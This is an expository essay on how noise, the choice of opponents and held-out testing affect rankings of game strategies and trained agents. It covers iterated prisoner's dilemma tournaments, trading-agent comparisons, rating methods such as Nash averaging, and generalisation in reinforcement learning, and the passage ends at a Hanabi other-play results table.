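When two tit-for-tat players sometimes err, their long-run average score does not depend on the error rate. It is the same whether they err once in a million moves or on 40% of them, and the same as if both tossed coins. Molander (1985), in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*, proved that tit-for-tat's performance deteriorates drastically at arbitrarily low noise levels.

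The error rate determines how long the decline takes. Each player copies the other's previous move, with one more chance of a flip, so the probability of cooperation in round $n$ is $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12(1-2e)^n$. Over a match of 200 rounds, the average payoff is about 2.90 with 0.1% errors, 2.46 with 1% and 2.29 with 5%. Molander's result is about long matches, and someone testing tit-for-tat at 0.1% noise for 200 rounds could easily conclude that noise hardly matters.

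The result also depends on errors being equally likely in both directions. Sigmund (2010), in *The Calculus of Selfishness*, derives a general formula for players who respond only to the opponent's last move. If such a player cooperates with probability $p$ after a cooperation and $q$ after a defection, two copies reach a long-run cooperation rate of

$$s = \frac{q}{1-(p-q)}.$$

For tit-for-tat with symmetric errors, $p = 1-e$ and $q = e$, so $s$ is one half. Sigmund points out that errors may well be lopsided, since someone who means to help may have no money, but hardly anyone gives money away absent-mindedly. If only cooperation can fail, $q$ and $s$ are both 0. The two players end up defecting forever, each earning 1 point a round instead of 2.25.

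Noise also lets an opponent get ahead of tit-for-tat by more than one round's payoff difference, which is impossible without errors. If the opponent's actual cooperation rate is $y$, tit-for-tat's is $e + (1-2e)y$, which is higher by $e(1-2y)$. Against an opponent that always intends to defect, with 5% errors on both sides, the difference is 0.045. Multiplying this by $T-S=5$ shows that the opponent's lead grows by 0.225 points a round, reaching about 45 points over 200 rounds, compared with 5 points without errors.

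### Two ways of stopping the feud

Molander proposed some unconditional generosity as a remedy and showed that it need not expose a player to exploitation. Generous tit-for-tat, which Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund described in 1992, always cooperates after the other player cooperates, and cooperates with some probability $g$ after the other player defects. For any fixed $g$ above zero, the cooperation rate in Sigmund's formula approaches 1 as errors become rare.

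If this were the only consideration, $g$ could be 1, but then the opponent could defect for ever at no cost. To find the limit, leave errors aside and consider an opponent trying to earn as much as possible. Generous tit-for-tat looks only at the opponent's last move, so the opponent needs to compare just three steady plans:

- Cooperating every time earns 3 points a round.
- Defecting every time meets cooperation with probability $g$, and earns $5g + (1-g) = 1+4g$.
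- Alternating earns 5 in each round of defection, which always follows a cooperation, and $3g$ on average in each round of cooperation. The mean is $(5+3g)/2$.

Against generous tit-for-tat, defecting every time beats cooperating only if the forgiveness rate $g$ is above one half. Alternating between cooperation and defection beats cooperating if $g$ is above one third, so generous tit-for-tat can safely forgive at most one third of defections. In general, the limit depends on the payoffs and is the smaller of $1-(T-R)/(R-S)$ and $(R-P)/(T-P)$. The website Frozen Evolution, which credits the strategy to Nowak and Sigmund's 1992 work, gives a forgiveness rate of 30%, just below the one-third limit.

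Win-stay lose-shift, also known as Pavlov, repeats its last move if that earned $T$ or $R$ and switches if it earned $P$ or $S$. Suppose two copies are cooperating and one defects by mistake. The defector earns 5 and defects again, while the other earns 0 and switches to defection. Both then earn 1, so both switch back to cooperation two rounds after the error. Equivalently, each player cooperates if the two moves in the last round matched and defects if they didn't. Two copies therefore always intend the same move, and after the first round they intend to cooperate with probability $1-2e(1-e)$, whatever happened before.

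The table gives each strategy's long-run average per round against a copy of itself, with $g$ set at one third, and its error-free average against an opponent that always defects.

| Strategy | Copy, no errors | Copy, 1% errors | Copy, 5% errors | Copy, 10% errors | Always defect, no errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 3 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 1 |
| Generous tit-for-tat | 3 | 2.97 | 2.86 | 2.74 | 0.67 |
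| Win-stay lose-shift | 3 | 2.95 | 2.78 | 2.60 | 0.5 |

Generous tit-for-tat scores slightly better than win-stay lose-shift when each plays a copy of itself, although it can take longer to recover from an error. Under generous tit-for-tat, each defection leads to another with probability two thirds, so an error produces three defections on average, counting the error itself. These normally fall in separate rounds, and each lowers the pair's combined score by 1 point, because the players get 5 and 0 instead of 3 each. Win-stay lose-shift also produces three defections, but two of them fall in the same round and lower the combined score by 4 points. The pair therefore loses 5 points in total.

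Both strategies' tolerance lowers their scores against a constant defector. Win-stay lose-shift tries cooperation every second round, which gives the defector an average of $(5+1)/2 = 3$, the same as it would have earned by cooperating. If $T$ were even slightly larger, defecting would earn more than cooperating.

Nowak and Sigmund (1993), in *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift*, reported that win-stay, lose-shift was unexpectedly successful in evolutionary simulations, in which mutation and selection acted on populations of probabilistic strategies. Wu and Axelrod (1995), in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, concluded from tournaments, simulations and theory that it was not robust. The two findings may be compatible. When win-stay, lose-shift defects by mistake against a player who always cooperates, it earns 5 points and so defects again. With rare errors, it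 spends about half of a long match exploiting such a player and averages about 4 points a round. Its success therefore depends heavily on how many constant cooperators and constant defectors it meets, and selection can change those numbers, which stay the same in a fixed tournament field.

Wu and Axelrod found that the best remedy also depends on the other players. Generous tit-for-tat was highly effective when the others had not adapted to noise, but a contrite version of tit-for-tat did even better when they had. A contrite player accepts retaliation for its own mistake without retaliating in turn, so two contrite players recover from an error with only two defections. But contrition can't end a cycle of retaliation that started with another player's mistake. If ordinary tit-for-tat defects by accident, the contrite player retaliates, tit-for-tat copies the retaliation, and the two keep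 taking turns defecting. Generosity works in this case because it doesn't depend on who made the error.

### The best strategies under four ranges of noise

Calculations for a few pairs can't show which of two hundred strategies copes best with noise, so Glynatsi and Knight (2020), in *A meta analysis of tournaments and an evaluation of performance*, ran more than 45,000 randomly generated tournaments. In each of 11,420 trials, they randomly picked between 3 and 195 strategies from the Axelrod library, a match length between 1 and 200 rounds, a noise level between 0 and 1, and a probability between 0 and 1 that a match would end after any given round. They ran four tournaments with each selection: an ordinary one, one with noise, one with random endings, and one with both.

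Each strategy's score was its median normalised rank, from 0 for first place to 1 for last, over all the tournaments it had entered. Strategies that Harper and colleagues had trained took 10 of the top 15 places in ordinary tournaments but none in noisy ones. The leaders in noisy tournaments were simple or tolerant strategies such as Tit for 2 Tats, which defects only after two defections in a row, and Cycler CCCCCD, which repeats a cycle of five cooperations and one defection.

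When Glynatsi and Knight plotted the leaders' ranks against the noise level, they found that the leaders ranked high overall because of tournaments with noise above 0.5 and did poorly below it. At 0.5, every strategy plays at random. Above that, most moves are the opposite of what the player chose. At a noise level of 0.9, Cycler CCCCCD defects in about 77% of rounds, while a strategy that always chooses to defect cooperates in 90% of them. In about half of the noisy tournaments, then, most moves were reversed, and choosing to cooperate was an advantage because it usually produced defection. The rankings are therefore weak evidence that training makes strategies fragile or that tolerance makes them robust.

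Glynatsi and Knight then counted only the 5,661 trials with noise below 0.5, and none of the original 15 strategies stayed on the list. Always defect came fifteenth, and most of the others were "meta" strategies, which run a team of strategies internally and choose among their moves.

The published version, *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies* (Glynatsi, Knight and Harper, 2024), changed the range again. Its main results on noise cover only levels up to 0.1, which leaves about 1,150 tournaments, and the analysis of the full range moved to a supplement. The paper still describes drawing the noise level from 0 to 1, and it appears to use the same tournaments, since the medians for the ordinary ones are the same.

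| Noise level | Tournaments | First place (median normalised rank) | Trained strategies in the top 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | about 11,400 | Evolved HMM 5 (0.007) | 10 |
| Up to 0.1 | about 1,150 | DBS (0) | 7 |
| Below 0.5 | 5,661 | MEM2 (0.061) | 0 |
| 0 to 1 | about 11,400 | Grumpy (0.140) | 0 |

Trained strategies are common again on the list for noise levels up to 0.1, and four of the seven were trained without any noise. Only two strategies, Spiteful Tit For Tat and Fool Me Once, are on both this list and the one for noise below 0.5. Tournaments with noise up to 0.1 make up about a fifth of those below 0.5, so the difference between the lists must come mainly from levels between 0.1 and 0.5.

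DBS, the Derived Belief Strategy (some later work calls it the Desired Belief Strategy), shows how far a verdict can swing. Au and Nau designed it for noisy games, to distinguish an opponent's accidents from deliberate changes of behaviour. In 2020 Glynatsi and Knight wrote that it ranked highly only in tournaments without noise. In 2024 it was the best strategy *with* noise. A likely explanation is that DBS looks for regular behaviour in its opponent and treats isolated departures from it as accidents, which works when one move in twenty is an accident but not when two in five are. (Glynatsi and colleagues infer from the median of 0 that DBS won every noisy tournament it entered, but such a median requires it to have won only about half of them.)

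Glynatsi and colleagues' upper limit of 0.1 is hard to justify by their argument that at high noise most of a strategy's actions are the opposite of what its designer meant. This is true above 0.5, but at 0.2 four moves in five still come out as intended. They also point out that researchers commonly use levels up to 0.1. Keeping to that range is good for comparing results with earlier work, but it doesn't help a user whose system fails 20% of the time choose a strategy.

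They also say that restricting the range did not affect their general results, but it must have changed the rankings, and it changed some of the statistics too. Over the full range, strategies that cooperated more reliably after mutual cooperation tended to finish lower, with a correlation of 0.414 between that habit and normalised rank. Up to 0.1, the correlation is −0.210, so the same habit went with finishing higher, and someone designing a strategy from these figures would draw the opposite lesson.

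Neither generous tit-for-tat nor win-stay lose-shift made any of the four lists. The calculations above mostly concern how well a strategy does against its own copy, and these tournaments left out such matches, so the results don't contradict them. A strategy's success depended on its score against a random draw from the library. The limit of one third on forgiveness protects a player from an opponent who works out the best reply, which most entrants in a library of fixed strategies don't do. In tournaments with noise up to 0.1, strategies that cooperated more often after being exploited generally finished lower, although the winners' rates clustered around one half. Omega Tit For Tat, designed to break the alternating defections that errors set off, came eleventh.

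Glynatsi and colleagues conclude that no strategy did well in every kind of tournament. A 16-state machine trained with noise came close, finishing between second and fourth on all four of their lists. They take this as a sign that training with noise produces better generalists. But the machine trained against strategies from the same library as its tournament opponents, so its success is stronger evidence that it can handle new conditions than that it can handle new opponents.

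A claim that a strategy is robust to noise therefore needs to include the range of noise levels and, if it rests on an average, how often each level occurs. Drawing levels evenly from 0 to 1 gives those that flip most moves as much weight as those that leave most moves unchanged. The claim also needs to include match length, because at 0.1% noise two tit-for-tat players lose 0.1 points a round over 200 rounds but 0.75 in the long run. Reporting results separately for each noise level would let readers apply their own weights. Glynatsi and Knight report six strategies this way, plotting rank against noise.

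### What the authors of the strategies would have done

As with payoff changes, using fixed strategies makes it possible to trace the whole change in a strategy's expected score to its cause, in this case errors and their consequences. For strategies with a short memory, the Markov chain gives the exact long-run result for any error rate, so there is no need to run matches.

But people write different strategies when they expect noise. A noisy tournament between programs written for an error-free game, such as Knight and colleagues' rerun of Axelrod's second tournament with noise, measures how those programs cope with errors their programmers had no reason to expect. It can't show which strategies would win if the programmers had known about the errors. Wu and Axelrod's results suggest that the winners would be different, since contrition overtook generosity once the other players had adapted.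 Tit-for-tat's long-run average of 2.25 against its copy is an exact result, but only for a fixed rule that a programmer could change. A programmer told to expect 5% errors could raise the average to 2.86 by having both copies ignore one defection in three.

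## How far a ranking depends on which strategies were entered

Adding a strategy to a tournament can change how the others rank, even if the payoffs and the error rate stay the same. Each strategy's total is the sum of its scores against all the entrants, so a new entrant adds a score to every total, and these added scores can differ by hundreds of points. The advice that Robert Axelrod drew from his two prisoner's dilemma tournaments therefore depends partly on which strategies were entered.

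### From two tournaments to general advice

For the first tournament, Axelrod invited programs from scientists who had studied the prisoner's dilemma. He received fourteen and added RANDOM, which cooperates half the time. Each match lasted 200 rounds, which the entrants knew in advance. Tit-for-tat averaged 504 points a match, four more than the runner-up, a program by Nicolaus Tideman and Paula Chieruzzi. The top eight programs were all "nice", Axelrod's word for programs that are never the first to defect.

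The second tournament was open to the public, and players could no longer tell when a match would end. Tit-for-tat won again. Axelrod concluded that it succeeded because it was nice, retaliated, forgave and was easy for other players to understand. He had called his first report a primer on how to play the game effectively. Rapoport and colleagues write that social scientists repeated his recommendation in hundreds of publications over the next thirty years.

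Tit-for-tat's second win is weaker confirmation than a win in an independent field would have been, because its first win helped make the second field favorable to it. Axelrod had sent the new entrants his analysis of the first tournament. Knight and colleagues point out that many of these entrants wrote programs that resembled tit-for-tat or were meant to cooperate with programs like it, and measured an average cooperation rate of 75% in the second field.

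### Two weak entries that decided the first tournament

Rapoport and colleagues reprint every score from the first tournament. When the top eight programs played one another, every score was between 594 and 602, so their order depended on the seven programs below them. It depended most on Graaskamp's program, which came ninth, and Downing's, which came tenth, both the kind of program Axelrod called a kingmaker.

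| Program, in order of finish | Against the top eight, including itself | Against Graaskamp | Against Downing | Against the other five | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 4,790 | 597 | 597 | 1,584 | 7,568 |
| Tideman and Chieruzzi | 4,793 | 310 | 601 | 1,803 | 7,507 |
| Nydegger | 4,790 | 433 | 158 | 1,907 | 7,288 |
| Grofman | 4,789 | 376 | 309 | 1,763 | 7,237 |
| Shubik | 4,790 | 348 | 271 | 1,802 | 7,211 |
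| Stein and Rapoport | 4,794 | 319 | 200 | 1,853 | 7,166 |
| Friedman | 4,790 | 307 | 207 | 1,798 | 7,102 |
| Davis | 4,790 | 307 | 194 | 1,786 | 7,077 |

Without Graaskamp's and Downing's programs, tit-for-tat would have come eighth out of 13, and Nydegger's program would have won. Downing's program cooperated almost throughout with tit-for-tat and with Tideman and Chieruzzi's program. It exploited Nydegger's, beating it 398 points to 158, and settled into near-constant mutual defection with several others. Graaskamp's program got close to full cooperation only with tit-for-tat. Against the other five programs outside the top eight, tit-for-tat earned less than any other program in the top eight.

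The evidence for tit-for-tat's advantage comes from its games with the two kingmakers. It was the only program that scored well with both, which could be taken as support for Axelrod's advice, but its results against most of the other programs were average or worse.

Rapoport and colleagues also divided the 15 programs into three groups of five, held a round robin in each group, and had the three winners play a final round robin, using the original scores throughout. They did this for all 756,756 possible divisions. Tit-for-tat reached the final more often than any other program, 42.1% of the time, but won only 11.0% of the tournaments. Tideman and Chieruzzi's program won 30.0%, and Stein and Rapoport's won 24.8%.

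These percentages are weak evidence of skill. Against most of the nice programs, the two leaders won by 600 to 595, which is what a program gets by cooperating for 198 rounds and then defecting twice. Axelrod's definition of "nice" evidently allowed defections at the end of a match. In a final against two such opponents, with each program also playing its own copy, a leader wins the tournament by one point in about 1,800 because of its late defections. If three of the other nice programs reached the final, they all tied on 1,800, and Rapoport and colleagues picked the winner at random. The format can clearly change the winner, but the leaders' advantage depended on knowing when the match would end, which players in Axelrod's second tournament did not know.

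The scores are just as close in a round robin among only the top eight programs. Stein and Rapoport's program comes first, five points ahead of last place. Rapoport and colleagues write that tit-for-tat tied for the lowest place, but in their table it ties with four others for third, one point above Grofman's program.

Ranking programs by wins instead of points changes the order far more and puts tit-for-tat last. Joss, which came twelfth on points, outscored 12 of its 14 opponents.

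### Opponents as a sample

Suppose a researcher wants to know which of two strategies would score higher on average against some large population of opponents. The researcher draws $n$ opponents at random and has both strategies play each of them $k$ times. The standard error of the difference between the two averages, which is its typical distance from the true difference, is then given by

$$\text{SE}^2 = \frac{\sigma_{\text{opp}}^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{match}}^2}{nk}.$$

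Here $\sigma_{\text{opp}}$ measures how much the true difference varies between opponents, and $\sigma_{\text{match}}$ measures how much the result varies between repeated matches with the same opponent. Repeating matches against the same 15 opponents increases $k$, which shrinks only the second term.

In Axelrod's first tournament, tit-for-tat led Tideman and Chieruzzi's program by an average of 4.1 points a match. The difference ranged from +287 against Graaskamp's program to −132 against RANDOM, with a standard deviation of 88. The standard error is therefore about 23 points (88/√15), more than five times the lead. If the opponents had been a random sample, the tournament would have given almost no evidence about which of the two programs was better in general.

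The strategies entered weren't a random sample, and tournament fields seldom are. Axelrod's first entrants were invited experts, his second were volunteers who had read about the first tournament, and a software library contains whatever strategies people thought worth programming. Nobody has said what population a field like this is supposed to represent, so no formula can give its error, and the 23 points only give a sense of scale.

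Even entering the same weak program twice can change the winner. RANDOM came last in Axelrod's first tournament. If he had entered two copies of it, and the second copy's matches had ended with the same scores as the first's, a different program could have won.

| | Against the other 14 programs | Against each RANDOM | Total with one RANDOM | Total with two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 7,127 | 441 | **7,568** | 8,009 |
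| Tideman and Chieruzzi | 6,934 | 573 | 7,507 | **8,080** |

Tideman and Chieruzzi's program gains 132 points on tit-for-tat for each copy of RANDOM, so adding a second copy turns its 61-point deficit into a 71-point lead. No other program comes within 250 points of either. The second copy doubles the weight of one weak opponent in the average without adding any information about the two leaders.

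### Rerunning the second tournament and adding to it

Knight and colleagues examined both sources of error. In their 25,000 reruns of Axelrod's second tournament, tit-for-tat won 63.2% of the time, and Otto Borufsen's program, third in Axelrod's ranking, won 31.4%. Borufsen's program plays much like tit-for-tat but can break out of repeated retaliation. It also checks every 25 rounds whether its opponent seems random or mostly hostile, and defects if so. Axelrod ran his tournament only once, so another set of random numbers could easily have produced a different winner. Tit-for-tat still had the highest average score across all the reruns, with 2.878 points a round to 2.861 for Borufsen's program.

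To see how much the result depended on which other strategies were entered, Knight and colleagues tried adding every combination of one to four of the 209 other strategies in the Axelrod library.

| New entrants | Fields tried | Tit-for-tat wins | Borufsen's program wins | A new entrant wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 209 | 84.7% | 14.8% | 0% |
| 2 | 21,736 | 71.7% | 26.9% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 1,499,784 | 60.8% | 36.6% | 0.3% |
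| 4 | 77,238,876 | 75.4% | 21.7% | 1.8% |

The 84.7% in the first row is exactly 177 fields out of 209, which suggests that each field had a single winner, decided by average scores. Tit-for-tat also wins the original field on average scores, so the comparable starting figure is 100%, and adding one newcomer lowers it to 84.7%. Knight and colleagues instead describe the first row as a substantial increase in tit-for-tat's chance of winning, apparently by comparison with the 63.2%, which is a share of single tournaments, each affected by chance. In the 32 fields that tit-for-tat did not win, the newcomer did not win either. Borufsen's program won 31 of them, and a program by Graaskamp and Ken Katzen won the other. It is unclear why tit-for-tat recovers with four newcomers, and Knight and colleagues offer no explanation.

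Knight and colleagues answer tit-for-tat's critics by arguing that it is very hard to displace as long as most of its opponents come from the original field, though they accept that this field suited it unusually well. The table supports their argument when the added strategies are picked without regard to how they play, but strategies chosen deliberately can lower tit-for-tat's rank more. When they added the small set of strategies from a tournament by Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin, tit-for-tat dropped to fourth, behind two generous strategies and Borufsen's program, although the original programs still made up most of the field. People who enter a tournament usually choose their strategies with some care, so this may be the more realistic test.

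With all 209 added, the original programs are a minority in a field of 272, and tit-for-tat falls out of the top 16. Borufsen's program is the highest-ranked original, in sixteenth place. Harper and colleagues had trained eleven of the top 16 strategies against opponents from the same library, so those strategies have much the same advantage in this field as tit-for-tat had in Axelrod's.

Noise changes the order again, and tit-for-tat handles it badly. With 1% noise and only the original 63 programs, Borufsen's program comes tenth, still ahead of tit-for-tat. In the field of 272, the best of the original programs comes fifth with 1% noise and third with 5%. Some programs that looked mediocre in 1980 may have had features that were not needed against their original opponents.

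### Trading programs that changed places

Research on automated trading has had a similar problem. Trading programs compete in a simulated market called a continuous double auction, where buyers and sellers can post a price or accept another trader's at any time. Each trader has a private limit price and earns the difference between that limit and the price of the deal. By 2008, published comparisons had led to an accepted ranking, with Adaptive-Aggressive (AA) ahead of IBM's GDX, then ZIP, then ZIC, which picks prices at random within its limit.

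Snashall and Cliff (2019), in *Adaptive-Aggressive Traders Don't Dominate*, trace the first doubts about AA's dominance to a 2015 master's thesis by Vach, who varied the proportions of AA, GDX and ZIP. In the 25 mixtures with more than one kind of trader, GDX did best in 14, AA in 10 and ZIP in one. Snashall and Cliff then ran more than a million market sessions with 16 buyers and 16 sellers, trying four programs at a time in every possible proportion. Their simple markets resembled those in the original studies of AA, and their complex markets had sudden or continuous price changes. The table gives AA's and GDX's profits as a percentage of the expected maximum, averaged over markets and mixtures. The third competitor was always a program called ASAD.

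| Markets | Fourth competitor | AA | GDX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, all traders get new orders at once | ZIP | **99.73** | 98.85 |
| Simple, all traders get new orders at once | ZIC | 95.14 | **95.82** |
| Simple, orders arrive continuously | ZIP | 99.01 | **99.87** |
| Simple, orders arrive continuously | ZIC | 95.28 | **98.19** |
| Complex | ZIP | 89.98 | **93.82** |
| Complex | ZIC | 85.10 | **89.78** |

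In the first pair of rows, replacing ZIP with ZIC put GDX ahead of AA, though neither ZIP nor ZIC came close to winning. The margins in those rows are under one point. In the complex markets, GDX led every time, and its lead was statistically significant in 16 of 18 comparisons.

In Snashall and Cliff's table, AA still comes out ahead in the conditions closest to the original ones, even with many more trials, but loses its lead when the competitors or the markets change. This suggests that the earlier claims resulted more from a lack of variety in the tests than from too few trials, which is the only cause Snashall and Cliff give.

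GDX did not remain the top strategy either. In *Methods Matter*, Cliff and Rollins (2020) ran another 1,140,000 sessions, each with only two kinds of trader, and counted how many sessions each kind won. In the simulator that Snashall and Cliff had used, AA beat GDX in 11,395 of 19,000 sessions when the market price was steady and in 15,420 of 19,000 when it moved. A second simulator let traders run in parallel, so that slow calculation put a trader at a disadvantage. In that simulator, AA barely led when the price was steady, and GDX won 10,303 sessions to 8,697 when it moved.

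In the parallel simulator, the Giveaway strategy beat both GDX and ZIP, whether prices were steady or moving. Giveaway offers its limit price. It earns nothing if it trades at that price, but it profits if a better offer is already on the market, because the deal goes through at the better price. The comparison could easily have left Giveaway out, since it was only a placeholder in the simulator's code.

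### Cycles, and ratings that ignore duplicates

With moving prices in the parallel simulator, AA beat Giveaway by 10,227 sessions to 8,773, Giveaway beat ZIP by 9,835 to 9,165, and ZIP beat AA by 9,769 to 9,231. This is cyclic dominance, as in rock-paper-scissors. No ranking of the three agrees with all the head-to-head results, so their order by average score depends on how often the pool includes the strategy each one beats.

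*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) describes such a cycle among Go programs. A version of AlphaGo with a value network won 70% of its games against a version with a policy network, the policy-network version won all its games against a program called Zen, and Zen won 60% of its games against the value-network version. Elo ratings, used in chess, give each player one number and predict results from the differences. For these programs, Elo predicted the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings.

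Balduzzi and colleagues show the effect of duplicates with three agents, A, B and C. A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each about 99% of the time. They measure each result by its log-odds, $A_{ij} = \ln\frac{w_{ij}}{1-w_{ij}}$, where $w_{ij}$ is the probability that agent $i$ beats agent $j$. A 99% chance of winning gives +4.6, and a 1% chance gives −4.6. All three agents average zero. Adding a second copy of C raises B's average to +1.15 and lowers A's to −1.15, so B appears to be the best agent only because the agent it beats was entered twice.

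Their remedy, Nash averaging, replaces the equal weights with weights taken from a game. Two players each choose an agent, or a mixture of agents, and the payoff is the log-odds of winning. The weights $p^*$ are an equilibrium mixture, one that no other mixture beats on average. If there are several, the method takes the one that spreads its weight most evenly. Agent $i$'s rating is

$$\sum_j A_{ij}\,p^*_j.$$

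A, B and C each get a weight of one third. If C is entered twice, A and B each keep one third, the two copies of C get one sixth each, and every rating stays at zero.

The method gives about 55% of the weight to ZIP, 25% to AA and 20% to Giveaway when applied to Cliff and Rollins's results for moving prices in the parallel simulator. These three tie with a rating of zero, followed by the program Shaver at −0.17, GDX at −0.70 and ZIC at −1.78. Entering ten more copies of ZIC would not change any of these ratings.

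The method has drawbacks. Balduzzi and colleagues note that a slight difference in the results can shift the weights sharply, and that users lose control over which opponents count. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) objects that the method may judge agents on only a few tasks even when there is plenty of data. The method also needs zero-sum results, so it can't use points from the prisoner's dilemma, where both players can do well.

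*Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) removes that last restriction. Its method draws a combination of strategies at random, one for each player, with probabilities chosen so that no player would gain on average by committing to a single strategy before the draw. Of all the probabilities that meet this condition, it picks those under which players would lose the most on average by switching. A strategy's rating is the average gain from switching to it, which is never above zero. Adding a copy of a strategy only repeats a condition that the probabilities already meet, so the ratings stay the same.

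For the prisoner's dilemma, though, the result may not be what a tournament organiser wants. With a pool of only tit-for-tat and always defect, 200 rounds and the standard payoffs, the method picks an arrangement in which both players use tit-for-tat once in 397 draws and always defect in the rest. A player who switched to either strategy would lose the same 396/397 of a point on average, so the two strategies get equal ratings, even though two copies of tit-for-tat earn three times as much as two copies of always defect. Marris and colleagues argue that payoffs tend to be high in arrangements where players lose a lot by switching, but in this one both players usually get the low payoff for defecting together.

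Another approach is to treat the results as votes. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) tests rating methods by adding eight clones to a group of eight agents and checking how well each method still ranks the original eight. One of the methods, Ranked Pairs, is a voting method from election theory under which cloning a candidate can't change who comes first. However, voting methods generally don't distinguish a narrow win from a large one.

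None of these methods can correct for a strategy that nobody entered. If ZIP had been missing from Cliff and Rollins's experiment, Nash averaging would have moved GDX from fifth place to a tie for first with AA and Giveaway, because ZIP lowered GDX's rating more than any other opponent did. Marris and colleagues found the same sensitivity in a variant of rock-paper-scissors. Their method rated all strategies equally however often each appeared, but it rated paper highest when the population had no players who mostly chose scissors. Reweighting can only use existing results, so finding a damaging opponent outside the pool requires a search for new strategies.

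## Trained agents placed in new environments and with new partners

A learned agent that scores well in the environments and with the partners it trained with may have learned the task, or it may have learned only those environments and partners. To find out which, researchers split a collection of environments or partners in two, train the agent on one part and hold out the other. They then freeze the policy, score it on both parts, and report the two scores and the difference between them, called the generalisation gap. They usually repeat the whole procedure with several random seeds. The held-out part must play no role in training or in choosing which agent to keep, because picking the agent with the best test score turns the test set into a second training set.

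Researchers can also change only what the agent trains on, then test the learned behaviour in new environments or with new partners. This shows whether a learning procedure produces behaviour that carries over, a question that doesn't arise for a hand-written strategy.

### Unseen levels of a video game

For years the most common benchmarks used the same environments for training and testing agents. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) objected to this practice in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* and built a game called CoinRun as an alternative. A character starts at the left of a level and earns a reward only by reaching a coin at the far right without hitting an obstacle. A program generates each level from a number, so billions of levels are available.

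Agents trained on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and one more agent trained on a new level every time. Each agent trained for 256 million time steps, regardless of the number of levels. The experiment was repeated five times with new training sets, and compared a simple image-processing network with a deeper one. The table shows the percentage of levels solved.

| Training levels | Simple network: training levels | Simple network: new levels | Deeper network: training levels | Deeper network: new levels |
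|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

With 100 training levels, both networks solved nearly all of those levels but only two thirds of new ones. The deeper network gained much more from additional training levels. It solved 96% of new levels after training on 4,000, while the simple network solved 88% after training on 16,000. This difference can't be seen from the gap between success rates on training and new levels alone, which was under two points in both cases.

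The number of training levels an agent needs depends on the game. In a maze game, the deeper network with added memory still had a gap of 12 points after training on 16,000 mazes, and the gap closed only at about 128,000. Cobbe and colleagues also tried several ways of discouraging memorisation in CoinRun. Adding randomness during training, for instance by replacing some of the agent's actions with random ones, helped more than any of the standard methods they tried. Action noise, which breaks down cooperation between two tit-for-tat players, can therefore help an agent that is still learning.

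A follow-up, *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019), introduced Procgen. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023) reports that leading algorithms show significant gaps in all 16 Procgen games.

An advantage of these tests is that the test levels are a random sample from a known population, defined by the generator. In the tournaments of the last section, nobody could say what population the entrants represented. With 10,000 test episodes and a success rate of two thirds, the standard error for a single agent is about half a percentage point. But the result holds only for levels from that generator. Cobbe and colleagues cite an experiment by Justesen and colleagues in which agents' success on levels designed by people depended strongly on which generator had produced the training levels.

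### Partners from another training run

Testing an agent with new partners can be cheap. A researcher trains several pairs of agents from different seeds and then swaps the partners. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) did this in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*. They put the results in a matrix whose diagonal entries are the joint rewards of agents that had trained together. If $\bar D$ is the average on the diagonal and $\bar O$ the average off it, the proportion of reward lost with an unfamiliar partner is

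$$R_- = \frac{\bar D - \bar O}{\bar D}.$$

In laser tag, where a player earns a point for hitting the other player twice with a light beam, the loss was 34.2% on the smallest map and 62.5% and 71.7% on two larger ones, even though the agents had all trained in the same way and differed only in their random seeds. The loss was only 0.3% in a game of gathering apples and 2.2% in a game of reaching a destination. Lanctot and colleagues write that this is presumably because neither game requires coordination.

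The laser-tag figures are a little hard to interpret. Players lose no points when hit, so the joint reward counts only successful hits. It could fall because players aim worse at a stranger or because they dodge better. As a remedy, Lanctot and colleagues trained each agent against a mixture of other policies. The losses fell to 5.5%, 8.2% and 15.0%, which suggests that the original agents had adapted too closely to one partner. On the largest map, the reward with unfamiliar partners rose from 5.71 to 15.90, while the reward with familiar ones dropped only from 20.15 to 18.72.

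Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) explain in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* how an agent can come to depend on its training partner even when the two play perfectly together. In their example, two players each choose one of ten levers without communicating, and they score only if they choose the same one. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Agents that train together settle on one of the nine and score 1 every time. But their choice among the nine is arbitrary, so two agents from different training runs match with probability 1/9 and average 0.11 points. They would score 0.9 if both chose the tenth lever, which is the only one they can single out without prior agreement.

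Other-play is a training method that looks for choices of this kind. The researcher lists the symmetries $\Phi$ of the game, meaning the ways of relabelling it that change nothing important, and trains the agent to do well with a partner whose labels have been shuffled at random:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{\phi\sim\Phi}\, J(\pi^1, \phi(\pi^2)).$$

Here $J$ is the expected joint reward, $\pi^1$ and $\pi^2$ are the two players' policies, and $\phi$ is one relabelling. An agent can't rely on "the third lever" if its partner's third lever may be any of nine.

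Hu and colleagues tested the method on Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25. Players see each other's cards but not their own, and give hints about colour or rank. Swapping the colours leaves the game unchanged, so they used these swaps as the symmetries. They built on SAD, the strongest learning method for Hanabi at the time. Some versions added a task (AUX) that trained the agent to predict which cards were playable. For each method, they trained 12 agents, using three seeds for each of four network designs, and paired them all with one another.

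| Method | With its own partner | With agents from other runs | Same, leaving out the worst agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 | 3.02 |
| SAD + other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 | 18.28 |
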